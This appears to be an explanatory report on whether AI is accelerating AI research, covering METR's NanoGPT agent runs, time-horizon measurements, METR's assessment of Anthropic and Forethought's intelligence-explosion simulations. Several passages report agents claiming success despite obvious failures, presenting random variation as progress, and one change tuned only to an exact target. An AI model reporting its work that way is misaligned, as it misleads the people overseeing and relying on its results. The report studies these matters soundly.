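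Some of the gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted about 70 percent of them. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer would have rejected one change that stopped updating part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target, because it worked only for that exact target. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which the model devised by studying how long each step took. But most of the changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help with other models.

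Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. The two contestants METR interviewed had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents had plenty of compute and still found little, so a shortage of chips can't explain why they stalled. They might have needed less compute with a better set-up, since METR gave them constant access to all 32 chips and they ran many wasteful experiments. These results are weak evidence about larger models, because a NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes.

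The human records also give evidence about how fast ideas become harder to find. As the record training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, each 1 percent improvement took about the same amount of work. In Jones's equation, that means a β near zero. If β stayed there, the return to research would be far above the threshold for acceleration. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range. The evidence for it comes largely from a language model's guesses about working hours, and earlier improvements had cost much less, about $200 for each 1 percent. Those early records were mostly set with methods that other researchers had already worked out.

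The expenditure horizon covers only agents working alone. A person using an agent might do better than either could separately, and METR thinks an experiment on such teams would be valuable but hard to organise.

### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR compare research to picking apples from a tree to explain why agents improve quickly and then stall. Each apple is a possible improvement. Agents pick faster and more cheaply than people but can't reach as high. They therefore do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, as they did on RE-Bench.

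A made-up example shows how this works in money. Suppose an agent's total improvement is

improvement = 1.5% × (1 − e^(−spending/$1,000))

The agent finds a 0.95 percent improvement with its first $1,000 and only another 0.35 percent with its second, and its total can never exceed 1.5 percent. People deliver a 1 percent improvement for every $2,500, however much the developer spends. The two achieve the same improvement at about $3,650, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

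A sensible developer would switch from the agent to people much earlier, after spending about $1,320, when the next dollar would buy the same improvement from either. By then the agent has delivered a 1.1 percent improvement that would have cost $2,750 from people, so the developer has saved about $1,430. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it the better measure of an agent's economic value, though harder to estimate.

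In the model, an agent's results also depend on who did the earlier work. If people pick apples at every height, they leave fewer for everyone, which doesn't change how agents compare with people. But earlier agents strip the lower branches, leaving fewer apples for the next agent. The NanoGPT code that METR used already contained some improvements made by agents, so the horizons it measured may be too short.

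In this model, more compute helps an agent find the improvements within its ability faster, but doesn't help it find harder ones. A developer whose agents have stalled therefore needs better agents, because extra copies of the old ones add little. Newer agents do seem able to find harder improvements. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress on NanoGPT, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements after several thousand dollars of spending, though each doubling of spending brought only roughly the same gain as the one before.

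If agents' gains eventually shrink no faster than people's, people will never overtake them and there will no longer be an expenditure horizon. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "R&D automatability" for the point at which AI, without human help, can make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make for the same cost. A developer could reach that point and still employ people, for example because regulations required it.

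### Longer tasks and less certain measurements

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, covers a wider range of work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which has this general form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

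Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the agent's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. If b is 1, t must fall to a quarter of h for that chance to reach 80 percent.

By early 2026 the best agents could do most of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 tasks that METR thought would take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured the human time for only five of them and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

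The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

The rate of growth is still more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it could change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

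METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI agents can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this growth of about tenfold a year continues, agents will progress from week-long to month-long tasks in a little over seven months, reaching them in 2027. The slower trend that Whitfill and colleagues used put this in 2029, even without a slowdown in compute.

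The results were much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing good tests is part of AI research. An AI that can't do it would depend on people to tell it which changes are improvements.

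Research tasks that depend on judgement are hard to measure as well as to perform. A program can time training code thousands of times a day, but someone at METR has to read each proposed test and decide whether it would be useful. This also makes it harder to train models on such tasks. Models' judgement could therefore improve more slowly than their coding, and testers would take longer to notice any improvement.

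### Choosing the next step

Anthropic measured a smaller kind of judgement, the choice of what to try next in an investigation. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a direction that led the work off course. Given only the work up to that moment, various Claude models proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

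Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points. Mythos Preview's lead over the researchers is therefore too large to be luck, but the size of its improvement over Opus 4.5 is uncertain.

The 64 percent doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. As Anthropic points out, the test used moments where the researchers had gone wrong, so an ordinary colleague might also have beaten their choices more than half the time. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher chose well and the model might have made a mistake. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge compared a step that had visibly failed with one that only looked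 promising.

The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. It may still overstate the improvement. The researchers were working with Claude when they took the wrong turns, and some of those turns may have followed suggestions from the models available at the time. If so, older models would be more likely to repeat those mistakes, while a new model might make different ones.

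After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days. This is one example, chosen by Anthropic, and the problem suited an agent well because Claude could check each guess quickly by testing whether a job still crashed.

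### Whole research projects

Agents failed most completely when they had to carry out a whole project. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper using a chain of six AI agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

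Trehan and Chopra found that agents repeatedly had the same problems. The agents fell back on methods common in their training data, drifted from the plan when it became hard to carry out, and lost track of earlier decisions on long tasks. They also declared success despite obvious failures, lacked knowledge of the field, and designed poor experiments. An agent with these problems can still speed up a piece of code, because timing the code soon reveals a false success, but in a research project an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

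METR's NanoGPT runs in 2026 showed some of the same weaknesses as the four attempts with models from 2025, which are a small and ageing sample. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 presented random variation as progress. Agents often stopped before they had tried very hard, so METR's set-up had to keep pushing them. Even the better agents spent much of their effort adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them different combinations of a few numbers.

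In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model well when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did only as well as the weak model alone, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed their own hypotheses, shared results with each other and designed every experiment.

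The agents' budget was not vastly larger than the people's. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, two researchers each working a 40-hour week would cost $12,000, before compute. The result is therefore an exception to the pattern of agents falling behind people on large budgets, and it suggests the pattern depends on the problem. Far fewer people had worked on Anthropic's version of this problem than on NanoGPT, so more easy improvements may have remained. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not work as well on models of the size Anthropic sells.

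### Research that takes months

Test tasks are more clearly defined and easier to check than most research. METR writes its tasks so that someone new to the project can understand what to do and a program can check the answer. In its follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that similar models' general capability scores would predict on METR's tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

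Part of that gap may come from the human completion times used to measure task length. METR's testers are new to each task, while a company's own engineers know its code and work faster, so the same work counts as a longer task in METR's tests. That would not make agents more useful inside the companies, because a developer deciding whether to replace its researchers has to compare the agents with people who already know the work.

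Anthropic thinks AI could greatly speed up progress even without good judgement. It argues that major new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Results from the NanoGPT contest give this some support. In April, METR (2026) classified 77 of the contest's records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderately original ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ideas contributed a further factor of 1.5. Four of the records named an AI agent as a co-contributor. All four were real improvements, but none involved a deep idea, which METR notes is also true of many recent human records.

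However, many of the shallow improvements depended on deeper work elsewhere. The twelfth record made training about 30 percent faster, mainly by adopting a new software library designed by other engineers. By METR's count, ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, while ideas they invented made it only 1.6 times as fast. A self-improving AI that had moved beyond human research could not rely on people to supply such ideas. Contestants also get little credit for ideas that prove useful outside the contest. The third record introduced Muon, which developers now use to train very large models, and in the contest no agent has contributed anything comparable.

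Anthropic acknowledges that even if agents can do most of the incremental work, they still need chips to test it. METR expects some improvements to leading models to be cheap to test, but testing others may require millions of dollars of training compute.

GPT-5.5 could try 650 variations on NanoGPT because each training run took about a minute and a half. If each run took a week and the agent could run four at a time, the same search would take more than three years. The agent would have to run far fewer experiments and choose them better, and the tests so far provide little evidence that it could.

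## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies are in the best position to measure how much AI speeds up research on their largest models. They know how fast their unreleased models are improving, how much compute each project uses and how their staff work, but they publish little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) drew on internal access that METR called unprecedented. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

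### A doubled pace

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models.

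The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimated that Anthropic's models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

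METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Epoch AI has evidence against this. The best ECI score among all developers rose 90 percent faster from April 2024 than in the two years before, so METR's comparison period was already fast. But that earlier speed-up coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, before AI agents did much research. The rate of progress can nearly double for other reasons, so a doubling alone is weak evidence that AI caused it.

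METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the figure is 80 percent and the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025.

People still lead the work. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". A doubled pace of work also does not by itself amount to self-sustaining acceleration.

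### Mythos and the gap between tests and work

Much of the earlier public argument about acceleration concerned one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026 and scored well above the previous trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautioned that Mythos was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. If so, scores would jump once and then rise at the old rate. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance.

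METR's later evidence answers most of this objection. METR found that training compute had not grown faster, which does not fit a one-off jump in compute. It also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could still fit a single step at Mythos, but that the internal models rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. Anthropic's statement that people were responsible for the Mythos gains is also compatible with METR's view, because METR attributes the current acceleration, but not its start, mainly to AI.

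It is harder to answer Naam's objection that test scores greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work inside companies. METR's new measurement has the same weakness, because AECI combines results on well-specified tasks, many of which have become too easy for the latest models. METR says the link to broader abilities is uncertain.

However, Naam's comparison is about how capable AI is, while METR's is about how fast it is improving. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 131 days and real work always lags the tests by a factor of 33, Naam's figure for OpenAI. AI would reach each level of real work about 22 months after it reached that level on the tests, but it would improve just as quickly. Naam's objection would undermine the claim of acceleration only if the gap between tests and real work had been growing since October 2025. Nobody has published the repeated measurements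 that would show whether it has.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

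The redactions matter most for the question of whether chips will limit further progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expects research to need few extra chips or expects Anthropic to get plenty of them. Those possibilities have opposite implications for a software intelligence explosion.

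METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so they were probably not trying to confirm what they already believed.

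Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. According to Cotra, its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

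According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same risk report added that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

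The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public wording conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

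### From lines of code to faster progress

Anthropic also publishes its own figures, which nobody outside the company has audited. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its software, as Tom's Hardware reports, and a typical engineer adds eight times as much code as in earlier years. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26 to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

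Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated in a July 2026 note how much faster the eightfold rise in code could make research. The first step is to convert code into uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output:

uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Thinking, writing and planning experiments take up the other half, and the formula assumes that AI doesn't help with those.

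The next step uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research is

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

With the same compute, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Capability growth speeds up by less, because part of it comes from larger training runs. Cotra's figures imply that better algorithms provide between half and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. If so, algorithms that improve 1.8 times as fast make overall progress only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

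| Quantity | Increase | Reason it is smaller than the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | Coding is only half the job |
| Speed of research | 1.8 times | Experiments also need compute |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.4 to 1.5 times | Larger training runs provide the rest of the growth |

The uplift estimated from code output is not very sensitive to the assumed elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. Kwa's formula assumes an elasticity of 1. If the two substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would respond to faster coding by spending more time on other work, and AI would need to make them 23 times as fast at coding for them to produce eight times as much code. If the elasticity is 2, they would spend most of their day coding, and AI would need to make them only about five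 times as fast. The uplift is between 2.7 and 3 in both cases.

The eightfold rise in code output rules out an elasticity of zero between coding and a researcher's other work. With an elasticity of zero, researchers would need the two in fixed proportions, so even instant coding could only double their output of code, by freeing the half of their time they used to spend on it. The elasticity between researchers and chips is separate, and this evidence does not rule out a value of zero for it.

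The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI pads Anthropic's code by a similar factor, about 1.8, the real increase is 4.4-fold. The uplift then falls to about 2 in a version of the model where AI helps less with important code. Researchers may also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long-running agents and a complete reworking of a project's statistics to check one result.

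On the other hand, if AI made all the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

The calculation also explains how Anthropic could report so much more code and still say in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. In Greenblatt's formula, the pace of research doubles only at an uplift of about 3.5. But code output was rising quickly. Compared with earlier years, it was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when the rise began.

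Counting lines of code leaves out researchers' other work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes instead to track how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic's catalogue of AI research work has 378 types of task. It covers more than coding, but the number of types AI can handle would not directly give the uplift. If AI could do 340 of them, the other 38 might still take most of researchers' time, and they could include choosing what to study.

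The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models has risen a hundredfold. This increase measures how much AI the company uses, but not how much research it gets as a result. An AI developer could use a hundred times as much inference compute because its agents had become far more useful, or because they had become just useful enough to leave running on minor tasks.

### Surveys and a randomised trial

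Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids all these conversions, but people have judged this badly in the past. In a 2025 trial, METR had open-source developers work on their own tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to METR's summary, carried by the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, the developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent and experts had predicted 38 to 39 percent, but the developers took 19 percent longer with AI. Kwa recounts that they still believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

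The trial is now useful mainly as evidence about self-reports, because it used tools from early 2025 and some of the developers had little practice with them. METR tried to run a follow-up, but developers had become unwilling to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that 30 to 50 percent of them had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The follow-up therefore missed the tasks where AI helped most, so METR considers its newer estimate of the benefit a likely lower bound.

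In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The two figures differ partly because people use AI for extra tasks that are worth less than their main work. On one version of the value question, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

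The trial suggests how much these answers may need to be corrected. Taking 19 percent longer means working at 0.84 times the normal speed, while the survey's respondents remembered a gain of 1.3 times from about the same period. If people still overestimated by the same factor a year later, a reported gain of 2 times would be a real gain of about 1.3 times. This correction is very rough because the two studies covered different people and the trial measured speed, not value. Even with the correction, there would still be a large improvement between 2025 and 2026.

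Anthropic's staff report a much larger gain, a fourfold increase in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be equally happy to give up AI completely if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings, thinking and writing. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

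Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its AI was far from automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The same faults make it hard to trust staff surveys that suggest AI is close to automating research.

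### AI's help or extra chips

Cotra follows Kwa's reasoning in reverse, starting from METR's finding that the pace of overall progress has doubled. Because better algorithms are only one source of progress, they would have to be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. Experiments need compute as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, the uplift to labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the uplift in October is about 10 times.

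Cotra's tenfold figure means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. It is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report from their internal models. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because people have estimated their own speed badly and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally.

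This figure is also well above Kwa's 2.8 for the spring. Some of the gap may be because AI models improved in the months between and Kwa counted only help with coding. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers an explanation that does not require such a large uplift. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. If AI lets researchers propose and code many more experiments, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more chips to run those experiments.

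In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of K combined with K times the experimental compute makes research K times as fast. The exponents attribute 55 percent of that speedup to the uplift and 45 percent to the compute. METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to the extra compute. The remaining 20 percent comes from other factors.

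When compute rises in step, Cotra's 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up in algorithms requires an uplift of only 2.5 to 3, close to Kwa's estimate. Without the extra chips, the same uplift would have made overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. If Tadepalli is right, less than half of the acceleration METR measured would have happened with a fixed number of chips.

Interviews with Anthropic's staff give Tadepalli's argument some support. He quotes one researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and others describe trying many more ideas at once. METR found that experimental compute would not be a significant bottleneck over the next year, but Tadepalli replies that this could be true simply because Anthropic can keep adding chips or move them from other uses.

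Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives instead of measuring it, which weakens the argument. Additional chips may be expensive, since the company has to buy them or take them from training runs and customers. The more expensive they are, the less compute Anthropic would have added and the more of the credit belongs to AI. But Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches METR's 80 percent only if each doubling of experimental compute makes further compute about 2.5 times as expensive.

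The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. But that would leave open how fast Anthropic could progress without new chips. Anthropic has published how it divides its compute for only one point in time. The same breakdown over time, going back to 2024, would show whether experimental compute began to grow faster when progress sped up.

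## Simulations and expert forecasts of how fast and how far

METR measured a doubling in the pace of progress at a company where people still lead the research. Nobody has observed what happens once AI does all the research, so estimates for that stage come from simulations and expert judgement.

### The first year of full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates a developer that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation assumes that the developer's stock of chips stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The paper counts every source of progress except compute as "software", including better data.

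| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over. After that, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. A fourth, less important input, p, measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and has a middle value of 0.3. The simulation proceeds one doubling of software at a time:

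next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount after each doubling, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limits of software. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress then slows.

They assume that software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. With the middle value of every input, the doublings shorten to just under 9 days and then lengthen again. The developer makes a little over four years of AI progress in the first year. Drawing the inputs at random from their ranges many times gives these probabilities:

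| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 percent and warn against trusting the exact numbers. For scale, the first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3 came three years after that.

The one-year figures depend almost entirely on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent progress, so without new chips, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up would achieve that in one year, and their range gives a 60 percent chance of an initial speed-up at least that large. Ten years of progress in one year would require a constant speed-up of 20, and the chance of drawing at least that is 17 percent. The feedback loop barely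 changes either probability because it speeds up progress in some simulations and slows it down in others. It matters much more for short bursts. Three years of progress in four months would require a constant speed-up of 18, and the chance of drawing at least that is only 21 percent, but such a burst occurs in 41 percent of the simulations.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Estimates from five AI researchers imply that software progress would speed up about tenfold when they judged the total, and 28-fold when they judged each source of the gain separately. A simple economic model gives 15-fold. Forethought chose a middle value of 8, lower than these estimates, because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

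The simulation also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute at 1, so research speed has no cap. With an elasticity of 0.71 and equal weights, the cap of 5.7 would limit the developer to slightly less than three years of progress in one year, even if ideas never became harder to find.

The middle value of r comes from a chain of adjustments to an estimate for computer vision.

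| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Record of computer vision research | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for methods that need larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is larger than the 0.2 gap between the final figure and the threshold, so an error in any one of them could change the result from acceleration to a slowdown.

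### Waiting for the next model

A better learning algorithm doesn't help research until the developer trains a model with it. If training takes three months and software doubles every nine days, about ten doublings occur before the next model can use them.

Davidson and Houlden therefore test a variant in which the developer uses some of its gains to shorten training runs. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, training time has to halve. If doubling the pace would otherwise take five doublings of software, it takes six in this variant. The probabilities change by only one or two percentage points, partly because the developer can also let training take longer as progress slows.

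This variant assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, but each run takes some minimum time because the steps of gradient descent must happen in sequence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, began simulating the leading company's training runs explicitly in August 2026, and its model then predicted somewhat slower progress after automation.

### How far software could improve

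Forethought estimates the distance to the limits of software by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime. Suppose the first AI that can automate research takes 10^28 operations to train and then matches a human expert using the same amount of inference compute. Its training would then be 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. Davidson and Houlden widen this estimate to between 100 and a million times.

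Human learning is not the limit either. They list seven ways to improve on it and guess a gain for each.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
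| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest gain comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. Under this rule, a language model should be trained on about 20 data points per weight. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one per second. By this standard, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it takes in, though nobody knows whether a rule for Transformers applies to brains.

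Multiplying the seven gains gives a combined gain of between about 7,000 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10^10, partly because the categories may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 10^6 and 10^16.

Overlap between improvements is a serious problem for such a calculation. In the MIT team's training experiments, improvements saved far less compute together than their separate effects implied. The figure for human learning also covers only one lifetime and leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. Even the bottom of the range, a millionfold gain, is more than a thousand times the 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for 2019 to 2026. Larger gains may be possible, but they would be unprecedented.

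Forethought also uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to describe what a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress at the recent pace, might mean. A developer that started with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, could end up with 30 million that are much more capable and think 120 times as fast as a person. So even the nearest limit in the simulation would still allow AI far better than human researchers.

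### When chips join the loop

Chips have limits too, but physics gives a firmer basis for estimating them. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from the energy that computation needs. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, would allow roughly 3 × 10^19, or three million times as many. Current chip technology could probably deliver only about a 200-fold improvement.

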